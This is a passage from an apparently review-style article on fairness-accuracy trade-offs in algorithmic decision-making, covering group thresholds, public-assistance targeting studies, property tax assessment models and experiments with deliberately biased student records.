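*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives examples in which the loss of accuracy is much greater. Suppose half of all applicants repay. Group membership alone predicts repayment correctly for 95 percent of people, and having savings predicts it correctly for 90 percent of people in each group. The most accurate yes-or-no model approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other. Its output is the same for everyone in a group, so no later adjustment of that output can separate those who will repay from those who won't.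 To satisfy equalized odds, the adjusted model must give everyone the same chance of approval, which makes it right half of the time. A model that used only savings would have satisfied equalized odds with 90 percent accuracy.

The model lost the information about savings when it turned probabilities into yes or no. If it had kept the probabilities, applicants in the first group would have scores of 99 percent with savings and 68 percent without, and those in the second group would have 32 percent and 1 percent. A cut-off of 80 percent for the first group and 20 percent for the second would then approve exactly the people with savings. But keeping probabilities is not always enough. Woodworth and colleagues also considered a linear model limited to a few features. When limited to one, it uses group membership and ignores savings, so everyone in a group gets the same score and no cut-off can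 separate people with savings from those without.

Cruz and Hardt found no such failure among their 11,000 models. They suggest that gradient boosting comes close to the ideal score on large tables of records. Their evidence is weaker for small datasets because results on the medical survey varied widely. They also did not test images or text, and Rystrøm and colleagues found that thresholds worked badly on their small set of eye pictures. The census study covers only equalized odds, and only correction methods with usable public software. Its predictions, like those on Adult, do not lead to any decisions.

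### Too little data

Even a developer with ideal methods cannot guarantee exact equality, because the thresholds come from a sample. In an example from Woodworth and colleagues, a sample has two good borrowers from one group and three from another. Recall can be 0, 50 or 100 percent in the first group and 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent in the second, so the two can match only if the lender approves all the good borrowers or none of them.

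Larger samples make near-equality possible, but checking it takes many records. Woodworth and colleagues proved that a simple test can tell a model with no gap from one with a gap of at least α, and be wrong with a probability below δ, if the number of records exceeds

16 × log(32/δ) / (α² × *P*)

where *P* is the population share of the rarest combination of group and label. For a 5-point gap, 95 percent confidence and a *P* of 5 percent, this comes to about 830,000 records. The formula has to cover the worst case, so a smaller sample will often do. Still, census researchers have that many records and most lenders and hospitals do not.

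Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, studied how a shortage of data affects a developer who must use one model for everybody. They considered linear models for two groups, red and blue, and measured unfairness by the difference between the groups' average squared errors. In the usual case, the developer can reach every point on the Pareto frontier by minimising

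λ × error for red + (1 − λ) × error for blue

with some weight λ between 0 and 1. With limited data, the developer ends up with a higher weighted error than intended. The increase can also fall mostly on one group, and sometimes one group's error rises while the other's falls. The model then behaves as though the developer had chosen a different λ.

The researchers also worked out how to divide data collection between the groups. If similar features predict the outcome in both groups, a developer should collect more records from the group that has more weight in the formula and whose features vary more. If the groups differ greatly and the developer does not already know how the features are distributed, the developer should collect similar numbers from each. A lender with many records from one group and few from another may therefore gain more from new data on the smaller group than from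 a more sophisticated correction. These results do not apply directly to separate thresholds, which in effect give each group its own decision rule.

### The best possible decision rules

Cruz and Hardt compared existing methods, which leaves open whether a future method could do better. Wilms and Heitz (2026) answered this in *Fairness vs Performance* for fairness measures based on a single rate, such as the selection rate or recall. They proved that, among all possible decision rules with the same features, those on the Pareto frontier apply a fixed threshold for each group to people's true probability of the outcome. Their proof shows that if a rule selects some people and rejects others in the same group who have a higher probability, the decision-maker can usually gain by swapping some of them without changing the fairness measure, and that only a threshold rule can't be improved this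 way.

The theorem does not cover equalized odds, which combines two rates, so it does not conflict with the need for randomisation there. It also implies that the best rule can select people below a threshold instead of above it if the fairness measure counts the benefit or harm to each person. Wilms and Heitz consider a treatment that helps sick patients as much as it harms healthy ones. In their invented population, the best way to make the two groups' average benefits nearly equal was to treat the patients in one group who were least likely to be sick. Few doctors would call this fair, because it lowers that group's average benefit to match the other's.

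They also compared separate thresholds with an in-processing method on Adult. The thresholds gave higher accuracy at every gap in selection rates. Part of that lead may arise because they chose the best of 10,000 threshold pairs on the same test records they used to report the results.

### The use of group membership

To apply separate thresholds, an organisation must know each person's group when it makes the decision. Users of Cruz and Hardt's software must supply this information for every prediction, according to socialfoundations' *Achieve error-rate parity between protected groups for any predictor*. Corrections to the data or the training usually need it only during development. Many critics object more strongly that two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their race or sex.

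In the United States, this is often a legal problem as well. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A model that scores job applicants could well count as such a test. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from basing decisions on race or sex, and Fallah and colleagues note that the common interpretation also rules out separate models for different groups. Strict scrutiny is a further legal obstacle for courts and other public bodies, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues raised about bail decisions.

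European Union law has a similar conflict. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin, but it allows member states to take measures to compensate for disadvantages. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, including ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That permission does not settle whether a person's group may affect the decision.

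Defenders of separate thresholds reply that a single threshold is not neutral when scores are less informative about one group. In the lender's example, good borrowers in group B were more likely to be refused because the model had less information about them. Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity moves the burden of this uncertainty from the applicants to the lender, which can pay for better data. Cruz and Hardt take no position on whether anyone should equalise error rates, and claim only that separate thresholds are the best way to do it.

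Another reply is that prohibiting explicit separate thresholds may not prevent a model from applying them implicitly. The in-processing method that Wilms and Heitz tested on Adult did not receive the protected attribute. When they reduced the gap in selection rates to 5 points, the method still selected people in one group at lower probabilities than people in the other, because other features revealed group membership. Menon and Williamson's formula also predicts this, since it adjusts the threshold by a person's estimated group. Wilms and Heitz ask whether such a model is also discriminatory, and whether the legal distinction between direct and indirect discrimination can be maintained if the model behaves like an openly group-based rule.

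An organisation that is not allowed to use separate thresholds in its decisions can still calculate them on test data, if it is allowed to hold the group information for that purpose. The calculation shows roughly how much accuracy it would lose by narrowing the gap. If a lender's current model is 79 percent accurate with a 20-point gap, and thresholds on the best available scores give 80 percent with a 5-point gap, the lender has a reason to look for a lawful model that comes closer to the second result. The comparison could also matter in court, since Wilms and Heitz point out that a discrimination case can depend on whether the decision-maker could have met its goal with less inequality.

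## Public assistance programmes and property tax

Unlike the census tasks, many public programmes have a fixed number of places, so a model that selects people for them has to rank candidates. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured how much separate thresholds reduced accuracy in four such settings.

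| Setting | Outcome to predict | Places | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jail mental health, Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | 500 | 12% | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Serious violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| School dropout, El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 10,000 | 25% | Students well above the usual age for their grade, and others |
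| Classroom crowdfunding, DonorsChoose | Request not fully funded within four months | 1,000 | 24% | Poorer schools and others |

Johnson County wanted to offer mental health care to people recently released from jail, before they were jailed again. San Jose has too few inspectors to visit all of its more than 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year. El Salvador's education ministry cannot afford to support every student who might drop out. The researchers worked with all three governments. They had no partnership with DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask the public to pay for classroom supplies, but its data are public, so others can repeat that part of the study.

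### Selecting the top k

A programme with *k* places ranks everyone by predicted risk and selects the top *k*. The researchers measured accuracy by precision because it shows what share of the places went to people who had the outcome.

Suppose 1,200 of 10,000 people will return to jail, and a model selects 500 people for a programme, including 300 of those 1,200. Its precision is 60 percent. It makes 200 false positives and 900 false negatives, so its overall accuracy is 89 percent, barely better than the 88 percent from selecting nobody. If precision falls to 59 percent, the programme reaches five fewer people who will return to jail, but accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. With a fixed number of places, the model with the highest precision also has the highest recall and accuracy, but a loss is much easier to see in precision.

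The researchers measured fairness by dividing one group's recall by the other's. They chose recall because the main harm in a programme that offers help is missing someone who needs it. If the 1,200 people were split evenly between groups A and B, and the model found 180 in group A and 120 in group B, recall would be 30 percent for A and 20 percent for B. The ratio would be 1.5, a gap of 50 percent. Ratios can look large here because recall is low for everyone. Even a perfect model could reach only 500 of the 1,200 people.

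To close the gap, the researchers gave each group its own cut-off while keeping the total number of people selected at *k*. They carried forward the number of places for each group, not the cut-off scores, because scores drift over time and the old cut-offs would select too many or too few people.

They also tested every model on data from a later period than its training data. A random split would mix old and new records, so a model could learn from events that had not yet happened when the agency had to choose. They trained models on one period and used the next to choose a model and divide the places between groups. They retrained the chosen model on the newer data and tested it on the period after that. They repeated this for ten periods in the jail and crowdfunding settings, nine in housing and five in the dropout setting.

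### Large gaps, small losses

Without correction, the gaps in recall ranged from 50 percent, in favour of white people in the jail setting, to as much as 250 percent in the dropout setting. A companion study by the same team found gaps of 30 to 100 percent in the same four settings, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Separate thresholds greatly reduced the gaps. In the jail setting, recall had been 40 to 100 percent higher for white people than for Black people, depending on the period, and was nearly equal after the correction.

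Precision changed by less than one percentage point in every setting. The p-values for the changes were 0.47 for housing, 0.71 for dropout, 0.83 for crowdfunding and 0.84 for jail. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero. These results are therefore consistent with the correction having no effect on precision.

These results do not prove that the correction does not reduce accuracy. Suppose a correction appears to lower precision by half a point, with a standard error of 2 points. The p-value is 0.80, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a gain of about 3.4 points to a loss of about 4.4, so the data do not rule out a true loss of 4 points. With only five to ten test periods per setting, a small loss could easily go unnoticed. A loss of one point would mean five fewer correct selections in Johnson County and 100 fewer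 in El Salvador.

A separate experiment gives a better estimate of the loss. The researchers applied the correction to all of their jail models in a single test period, and precision fell by only 0.06 points on average. The standard deviation across models was 0.9 points, so an agency might lose or gain about a point with any particular model.

### One model or one for each group

The researchers also tried a composite, which uses the most precise model for each group and then divides the places to equalise recall. This could raise accuracy because the best model may differ between groups, but the composite was no more precise than a single adjusted model and was worse at closing the gap between white and Hispanic people.

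Hispanic people made up only about 11 percent of the jail data, and the model that looks best on a small group may do so by chance. Suppose the programme needs to find 30 Hispanic people who will return to jail, and the chosen model appears to be 60 percent precise. The programme would then allot 50 places to the group. If the model's real precision is 50 percent, only 25 of the people selected will return to jail, and recall for the group is too low. When the researchers resampled the data to vary the Hispanic share from 5 to 38 percent, the composite did as well as the single model once the share exceeded 20 percent.

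In the companion study, *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) trained a separate model on each group's records. This made little difference in three settings, but in housing, which had by far the smallest dataset, it lowered precision considerably and reversed the gap.

The same study shows that fairness can appear to require a large loss of accuracy when a different correction is used. When the researchers chose a fairer model from those they had already trained, instead of adjusting the thresholds, closing the gap in crowdfunding reduced precision by nearly half. In the jail setting, this approach lost a large amount of precision and still left a recall ratio of 1.27. A method that adds a fairness constraint during training also did poorly, because it equalises error rates at the model's usual cut-off, while the programme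 selects people at a much higher one.

### Why the loss was small

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity itself keeps the cost down. When places are few, the cut-off is high, and many people just below it are about as likely to have the outcome as those just above. The programme can then exchange some of them with little effect:

loss of precision = (places moved / *k*) × (share with the outcome among those dropped − share among those added)

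In the example with 500 places, suppose the programme moves 60 places from group A to group B. If 50 percent of the people it drops and 48 percent of those it adds would return to jail, precision falls by 0.12 × 2, or about 0.2 percentage points. Recall is then 25 percent in group A and 24.8 percent in group B. But if only 25 percent of those it adds would return to jail, precision falls by 3 points and a gap in recall remains. The loss of precision also depends, then, on how well the model can identify people who will return to jail in the group that gains places.

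Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, tested the scarcity explanation on six datasets by selecting anywhere from 1 to 100 percent of people. On four of them, including Adult and COMPAS, fairness reduced precision most when few people were selected, contrary to the explanation. They found a negligible loss at low selection rates only when the model was good and the base rate was much higher than the share selected. El Salvador's programme meets at least the second condition, since about 25 percent of students drop out and it has places for about 3 percent.

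The average losses were small. Requiring equal recall lowered precision by 0 to 1.4 percentage points, averaged over all selection rates, and requiring equal selection rates lowered it by 0.1 to 6.9 points. Adding random noise to everyone's features in the Adult data reduced the loss from fairness corrections, because the model became worse for both groups and had less of an advantage to lose. Adding noise only to the disadvantaged group's features increased the loss, especially for equal recall.

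In theory, that cost has no upper limit. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) proves this for programmes with strict capacity and a model that is much more informative about one group. Imagine two groups of 1,000 people, each with 100 people who need help, and a programme with 100 places. The model identifies those in need perfectly in group A but does no better than chance in group B, so a place given to someone in group B has only a 10 percent chance of reaching a person in need.

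| Rule | Places, A | Places, B | People in need reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people reached | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Equal recall | 9 | 91 | 18 |
| Equal share of what is achievable | 50 | 50 | 55 |

Equal recall gives nearly all the places to the group where the programme can do the least good. If only 1 percent of each group needed help, and the groups were ten times as large, the programme would reach about two people instead of 100. Bachmat and Livni Navon propose the rule in the last row as an alternative. It compares the number of people reached in each group with the number the programme could reach by giving that group every place, which is 100 for A and 10 for B. With two groups, this rule always reaches at least half as many people as the most efficient rule.

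The four public programmes seem to have been far from this extreme. In Johnson County, the model was about equally good at ranking white, Black and Hispanic people near the top of the list, where the programme made its selections. Further down, it was worse at ranking Black people, so a larger programme, or one aimed at people with moderate risk, might have to give up more precision.

### A trial of the outreach

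The county did not know at first whether the people at the top of the list were the right ones to contact. The model predicted who would return to jail, and the people at greatest risk might have needed more help than a phone call or a visit could provide. Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, report a trial that randomly assigned people at high, medium and low risk either to the new outreach or to existing services alone. These are the results for the high-risk group over the following year:

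| Outcome | Without outreach | Estimated effect of outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the county's mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Any arrest in the county's two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| Any return to jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 | 0.08 |

Outreach clearly led more people to use mental health services. The other results point towards less contact with the police and jail, but each could be due to chance. The Covid-19 pandemic also disrupted both the outreach and the jail during the trial. Among people at lower risk, the effects on arrests and jail were small and inconsistent.

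This supports selecting from the top of the list, where equal recall had reduced precision so little. However, the trial compared levels of risk, not racial groups. If outreach works better for one group than another, for example because the county has current phone numbers for more of its members, equal recall will not give both groups the same benefit.

### Regressive property assessments

A property tax model does not choose between people but puts a value on every home. American counties usually tax a home in proportion to its assessed value, which is meant to be its market price. A fair assessment in this sense makes everyone pay the same share of their home's price. Assessments are regressive when owners of cheaper homes pay a larger share, as in this example with a tax rate of 1 percent:

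| | Sale price | Assessed value | Assessed value / price | Tax | Tax as a share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House A | $100,000 | $120,000 | 1.20 | $1,200 | 1.2% |
| House B | $500,000 | $450,000 | 0.90 | $4,500 | 0.9% |

The average error is 15 percent of the sale price (20 percent for A and 10 for B). A common measure of regressivity is the price-related differential, which divides the average of the two ratios by the ratio of the average assessment to the average price. Here it is 1.05 / 0.95, or 1.11. Under assessors' professional standards, anything above 1.03 counts as regressive.

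Corruption has caused some regressive assessments, but a lack of information is the more common cause. Buyers walk through a house before they make an offer, while an assessor may know only its size, age and number of storeys. An assessor who knew only the average price of the two houses would value both at $300,000, three times the price of A and 60 percent of the price of B. If better information moves the assessments closer to the real prices, to $110,000 and $475,000, the average error falls to 7.5 percent and the differential to 1.05, so accuracy and fairness improve together.

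In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) checked whether this happens in practice, using 26 million home sales between 2018 and 2023 in 95 percent of US counties. By one of their measures, assessments were regressive in 98 percent of the counties. Counties with more accurate assessments also tended to have fairer ones.

### Adding features

A comparison between counties cannot show what would happen if one county improved its model, so the researchers built models for each county and tested them on that county's most recent year of sales. In the first experiment, they compared a linear model that used three facts about each home with one that used up to 12 more.

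The second experiment was closer to a reform that counties could adopt. The basic model predicted a home's price from its current official assessment and the date of sale. The fuller model added Census data about the neighbourhood, such as income, education, age and unemployment, but not race. The researchers left out states that cap annual increases in assessments, because the law itself may make assessments there inaccurate.

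| | More facts about the home | Census data about the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Counties tested | 2,059 | 1,619 |
| Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly | 908 | 238 |
| Both improved | 907 | 229 |
| One improved and the other worsened | 1 | 9 |

Among counties with clear changes, accuracy and fairness improved together in more than 99 percent in the first experiment and 96 percent in the second. But most counties had no clear change, including 85 percent of those in the Census experiment. The first experiment started from a deliberately poor model, which left much room for improvement. The second is better evidence because it started from the assessments that counties actually use.

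In Franklin County, Ohio, using Census data lowered the average error by 4.4 percentage points and the price-related differential by 0.016. Across the country, average assessments fell in poorer neighbourhoods and in those where more than about 30 percent of residents were Black, and rose elsewhere. Owners in the neighbourhoods where assessments fell would therefore tend to pay less tax, although neighbourhood averages do not show which residents would gain.

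These findings are consistent with the proof that a fairness constraint cannot make the best available model more accurate, because Smith and colleagues gave their models new features. The findings also depend on the choice of fairness measure. A perfectly accurate assessment is perfectly proportional, just as a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds. If the researchers had instead required equal average assessments in rich and poor neighbourhoods, more accurate models would have been further from meeting that requirement.

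Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, overhauled its property assessments after newspapers investigated them. As part of this overhaul, the county adopted a model in 2019 that is made of many decision trees and uses Census data. Since then, owners of the cheapest 70 percent of homes have saved more than a billion dollars in property tax, though other parts of the overhaul may account for some of the savings.

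*Achieving Fairness and Accuracy in Regressive Property Taxation* (2023) proposes a smaller change to the same type of model, splitting the data into segments and running the model separately on each. A county with few sales might have trouble with this, since each segment would contain even fewer. A shortage of records probably hurt the separate housing models in San Jose.

### When the trade-off returns

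Accuracy and fairness can still conflict if a county mainly corrects errors that harm owners of expensive homes. Appeals often have this effect. Suppose a $100,000 house is assessed at $120,000 and a $500,000 house at $550,000. Only the second owner appeals, and the county lowers that assessment to $500,000. The average error falls from 15 to 10 percent, but the price-related differential rises from 1.03 to 1.06. In Cook County, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth between 2021 and 2023.

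A model can also become more accurate by moving its predictions closer to the average, which makes assessments more regressive. Smith and colleagues showed this with another measure of fairness, the slope of a line relating the logarithm of a home's assessment ratio to the logarithm of its price. A negative slope means that the ratio falls as homes become more expensive. When one model replaces another,

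change in slope = (change in variance of predictions + fall in squared average bias + fall in mean squared error) / (2 × variance of prices)

All the quantities on the right side of the equation use the logarithms of prices. Suppose the average bias stays the same and the mean squared error falls by 0.02. If the variance of the predictions stays the same or rises, the slope rises and regressive assessments become fairer. If the variance falls by 0.03, the numerator is −0.01, so the slope falls and the assessments become less fair. Census data tended to lower the assessments of cheap homes and raise those of expensive ones, which increased the variance of the predictions.

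The researchers found only small trade-offs. In Queens, New York, Census data reduced the average error by 0.9 percentage points and raised the price-related differential by 0.003. (New York is on the study's list of excluded states, so it is unclear why Queens is in the results.) The nine counties had little in common, and some of their trade-offs may be due to chance. Trade-offs could become more common as assessments improve, because a county near the Pareto frontier can correct fewer errors without making assessments less fair.

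### Sale prices as labels

Sale prices are better labels than arrests in one respect, because the county records what the buyer paid. But the price also depends on luck and each side's negotiating skill. Suppose two identical houses are worth $300,000 each, and one sells for $280,000 and the other for $320,000. An assessor who values both at $300,000 has made no mistake, yet the house that sold for less appears over-assessed and the other under-assessed. This makes assessments look more regressive than they are. The distortion should matter less when researchers compare two models on the same sales, because it affects both.

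Homes that sell may also differ from those that do not. The researchers reweighted the sales in ten counties to represent all single-family homes there, and the direction of the results changed in only one case.

Racial discrimination is a more serious problem. Smith and colleagues cite research finding that homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods were valued at up to 23 percent less than comparable homes elsewhere. Suppose a house would be worth $200,000 without discrimination but sells for $160,000, and the county assesses it at $180,000. The assessment is 12.5 percent above the sale price but 10 percent below the value without discrimination, so correcting the label for discrimination would raise the owner's tax. Smith and colleagues argue that assessments should still move towards sale prices, because these owners already lose money when they sell and should not also pay tax on value they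 cannot obtain.

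## Student records with bias added on purpose

When discrimination has distorted the labels in the test data, a fairness correction can appear to reduce accuracy even though it makes the predictions more accurate. Suppose five people from group A and five from group B apply for a job. Three in each group are qualified, but a past manager recorded two of the qualified people in group B as unqualified. A copying model reproduces the manager's records. A correct model selects everyone who is qualified. A careless model selects three people from each group, including two unqualified people from group B.

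| Applicant | Qualified | Recorded as qualified | Copying model | Correct model | Careless model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | Yes | Yes | Select | Select | Select |
| A4, A5 | No | No | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| B1 | Yes | Yes | Select | Select | Select |
| B2, B3 | Yes | No | Reject | Select | Reject |
| B4, B5 | No | No | Reject | Reject | Select |
| **Accuracy against the record** | | | 100% | 80% | 80% |
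| **Accuracy against the truth** | | | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| **Selection rates, A and B** | | | 60%, 20% | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% |

Replacing the copying model with the correct one closes the 40-point gap in selection rates and raises accuracy by 20 points. A developer who has only the manager's records would instead conclude that closing the gap lowers accuracy by 20 points. The developer also cannot tell the correct model from the careless one, because they have the same measured accuracy and the same selection rates.

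Measuring error rates by group does not help if the errors are counted against the manager's records. The model that copies those records makes no errors, so it satisfies equalized odds. The correct model appears to have a false positive rate of 50 percent in group B and zero in group A, because it selects two of the four people in B whom the manager recorded as unqualified.

This is consistent with the proof that a fairness constraint cannot raise the accuracy of the best available model. The proof applies to whichever labels the developer uses to measure accuracy, and the copying model is the best at matching the recorded labels.

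### When a constraint raises accuracy

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested the argument on data for which they had both biased and unbiased labels. They generated some datasets and made others from the COMPAS records, treating the rearrest labels as true and producing biased versions of them. They assumed that the outcome is equally common in both groups. The rates differ in the COMPAS data, so they removed records from one version of the test data to make them equal.

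The researchers compared an ordinary model with models corrected by reweighing and two other methods. The corrections sometimes lowered the F1 score on the biased labels, but the corrected models did better than the ordinary one on the unbiased labels. Their lead grew as the researchers added more label bias.

The result partly follows from the assumption that the two groups are equally qualified, since a model that selects them at different rates must then make some errors. But equal rates do not guarantee accuracy, as the careless model shows, so the experiment was still worth doing.

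Wick and colleagues also made positive examples from one group rarer in the training data, while keeping label bias at 20 percent. Reweighing and an in-processing method then overcorrected and favoured that group, because they had equalised the selection rates in unrepresentative data. The researchers' own method avoided this by using a second set of people without labels. It minimises

prediction error on labelled data + η × (difference between the groups' average predictions on unlabelled data)²

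where η sets the strength of the correction. This requires unlabelled data that represent the population, which a reviewer for the NeurIPS conference (2019) called a critical limitation.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, derived the conditions under which training on biased data with a fairness constraint produces the most accurate model. They assume that the records for group A are accurate, but that some qualified people in group B are missing or mislabelled. Suppose the best model would select 90 people in group B, of whom 60 are qualified. If two-thirds of the qualified people are missing from the training data, 20 qualified and 30 unqualified people remain. Ordinary training will then produce a model that rejects everyone like these 90 people.

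Equal opportunity requires equal recall in both groups, which can prevent a model from rejecting everyone in group B. Recall in B would then be zero, so the model would have to reject everyone in group A as well. If A is large, that causes too many errors to be worthwhile.

The best model still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. Suppose it selects 80 of 100 qualified people in group B, and the records mislabel a random half of the 100 as unqualified. The model will still select about 40 of the 50 people recorded as qualified, so its measured recall stays at about 80 percent. Equalized odds would rule this model out, because the mislabelled people it selects count as false positives in group B.

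For mislabelling alone, training with equal opportunity finds the best model if

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

Here *r* is group B's share of the population, η is now the error rate of the best model, and ν is the share of B's positive labels that are changed to negatives in the records. If B is a quarter of the population, the best model is wrong 20 percent of the time, and half of B's positive labels are changed, the left side is 0.45 − 0.05, or 0.40, and the method works. If B is half of the population, the error rate is 30 percent, and 80 percent of B's positive labels are changed, the left side is 0.20 − 0.36, or −0.16, and training produces a model that rejects everyone in both groups.

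Reweighing also works in this theory when qualified people are either missing or mislabelled, but it can fail when both happen. Statistical parity fails when qualified people are missing. If half of group B is qualified and half of those people are missing from the data, a perfect model should select only a third of those who remain, so forcing it to select half makes it worse.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal base rates, and equal error rates for the best model in each group. It also assumes that the bias affects qualified people at random. This assumption fails if a manager underrates only the borderline candidates in group B, because the best model would then identify a larger share of the people still recorded as qualified.

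### Correct labels and less informative features

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assumed instead that the labels are correct but the features are less informative about one group. In their example, an exam predicts who is qualified. In the advantaged group, unqualified people score 0 on average and qualified people score 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4, so the exam separates people less well. Scores vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is qualified. The example implies these rates:

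| | Cut-off | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 2.0 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Disadvantaged group, most accurate cut-off | 2.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Disadvantaged group, equal recall | 2.0 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 90.9% |

Equal recall lowers accuracy in the disadvantaged group by 2.4 points. Dutta and colleagues proved that there is always an "ideal" dataset on which the fair model is also the most accurate. In this example, unqualified people in the disadvantaged group also score 0 on average in the ideal dataset, so a cut-off of 2 is best for everyone.

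The loss of 2.4 points is still real, because the labels are correct and the extra people selected at the lower cut-off are unqualified. The ideal dataset describes what would happen if the exam worked equally well for both groups, and an employer cannot make that happen by changing the test data.

Dutta and colleagues also proved that a new feature improves the best achievable accuracy for a group only if it adds information about the outcome beyond what the existing features provide. Suppose the employer gives the disadvantaged group another test, on which unqualified people score 1 on average and qualified people score 2. At the same recall of 97.7 percent, accuracy rises from 90.9 to 92.7 percent, and the accuracy loss from equalising recall shrinks to 1.6 points.

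Cooper criticised this proposal in *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) for treating data collection as a neutral solution. An extra test takes applicants' time and reveals more about them. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that collecting more data can be a burden, but argue that job applicants often welcome an interview and that an employer can collect the extra information from everyone.

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, extended the criticism to the idea of a trade-off itself. They argue that researchers who measure one have already made moral assumptions, such as that mathematical equality can represent fairness. The resulting decisions may be unfair even if the proofs are sound. They want researchers to state these assumptions openly and to reconsider whether to describe fairness and accuracy as a trade-off. They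 discuss how to interpret the measurements and do not estimate how often biased labels have misled anyone.

### The experiment with student records

In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) tested how much biased test data mislead developers. They started with real student records in which men and women had similar results, added a known bias, and trained models on the biased version. They then tested each model on both the biased and the original data.

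The original records, before bias is added, represent a "fair world", an idea developed in *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023). In this framework, a good correction uses the biased data to produce a model that is accurate in the fair world.

| Dataset | Students | Group the bias was added against | Its share of students | Pass rate, all students | Original gap in pass rates |
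|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 649 | Boys | 40.9% | 84.6% | 5.7 points |
| StudentBalanced | 532 | Boys | 50.0% | 81.2% | 0 |
| OULADstem | 7,040 | Men | 81.7% | 48.2% | 2.5 points |
| OULADsocial | 7,632 | Men | 11.6% | 48.7% | 2.6 points |

Student contains grades from a Portuguese course, and StudentBalanced is the same dataset after the researchers removed some of the girls who had passed. The two OULAD datasets come from Open University courses, one in science and technology and one in social science.

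To add label bias, the researchers lowered the scores of the boys or men:

biased score = original score − β × half the range of scores + random noise

Everyone else's grades changed only by the noise. If grades run from 0 to 20 and β is 0.3, each boy loses 3 points before the noise is added. A boy who earned 12 then has 9, below the pass mark of 10, so his label changes from "pass" to "fail".

Selection bias was added to the student records in three ways. Random selection removes boys or men regardless of their results. Self-selection mainly removes those with low scores, as when less qualified women do not apply for a job but similarly qualified men do. Malicious selection removes boys or men who passed and girls or women who failed, which makes the gap between the sexes look larger than it is.

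The eight corrections included reweighing, deleting the column for sex, and massaging, which changes the training labels of people near the cut-off until both groups have the same share of positive labels. Two others were post-processing methods for equalized odds, one of which used a weaker form that keeps the scores calibrated. The remaining three were versions of reject option classification, aimed at equal selection rates, equal recall, or a small average gap in recall and false positive rates. The study did not cover in-processing methods. Its main results come from random forests, the most accurate and stable of the three model types it used.

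### Results under label bias

The versions of reject option classification aimed at equal selection rates and equal recall looked poor on both accuracy and equalized odds on the biased OULADstem labels, but they were the best of the eight corrections on the original labels. Massaging, deleting the sex attribute and the main equalized-odds method looked good on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the original ones. Legast and colleagues show the accuracies only in charts, without exact values, and describe the same pattern for the other datasets.

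The reversal has the same cause as in the example with ten applicants. If the researchers changed a man's label from "pass" to "fail", a model that correctly predicts a pass for him is counted as wrong on the biased test. A model can do well on the original labels only if its predictions differ from many of the biased ones.

Removing sex as an input worked badly on OULADstem, probably because men are 82 percent of the students. Most of the training labels were therefore too low, and a model without that input will underestimate both men and women. In OULADsocial, where men are only 12 percent of the students, label bias hardly changed overall accuracy but still created gaps between the groups.

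With label bias, the gap in selection rates was the same on the biased and original tests, because it depends only on the predictions. A developer who suspects label bias but trusts the sample can therefore rely on measured selection rates, but not on accuracy, recall or false positive rates.

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) reports a similar reversal in a comparison of five methods for choosing which people to collect labels for. One method, uncertainty sampling, picks the people for whom the model's predictions are least certain. It had the smallest accuracy gap between men and women when accuracy was measured on the observed labels, but the largest when it was measured on the outcome the researchers cared about.

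Datasets with both fair and biased labels would allow more tests like these, but they are rare. Lenders and Calders published one in 2023, made by adding biased labels to a real student dataset. According to Legast and colleagues, some corrections in the first experiments on it again did well on the biased labels and worse on the fair ones.

### Results under selection bias

Selection bias distorted all of the measures, including selection rates, though usually by less than label bias distorted accuracy. Suppose 120 men and 120 women take a course and 60 of each pass. Malicious selection removes half of the men who passed and half of the women who failed:

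| | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who remain | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| Women who remain | 60 | 30 | 67% |

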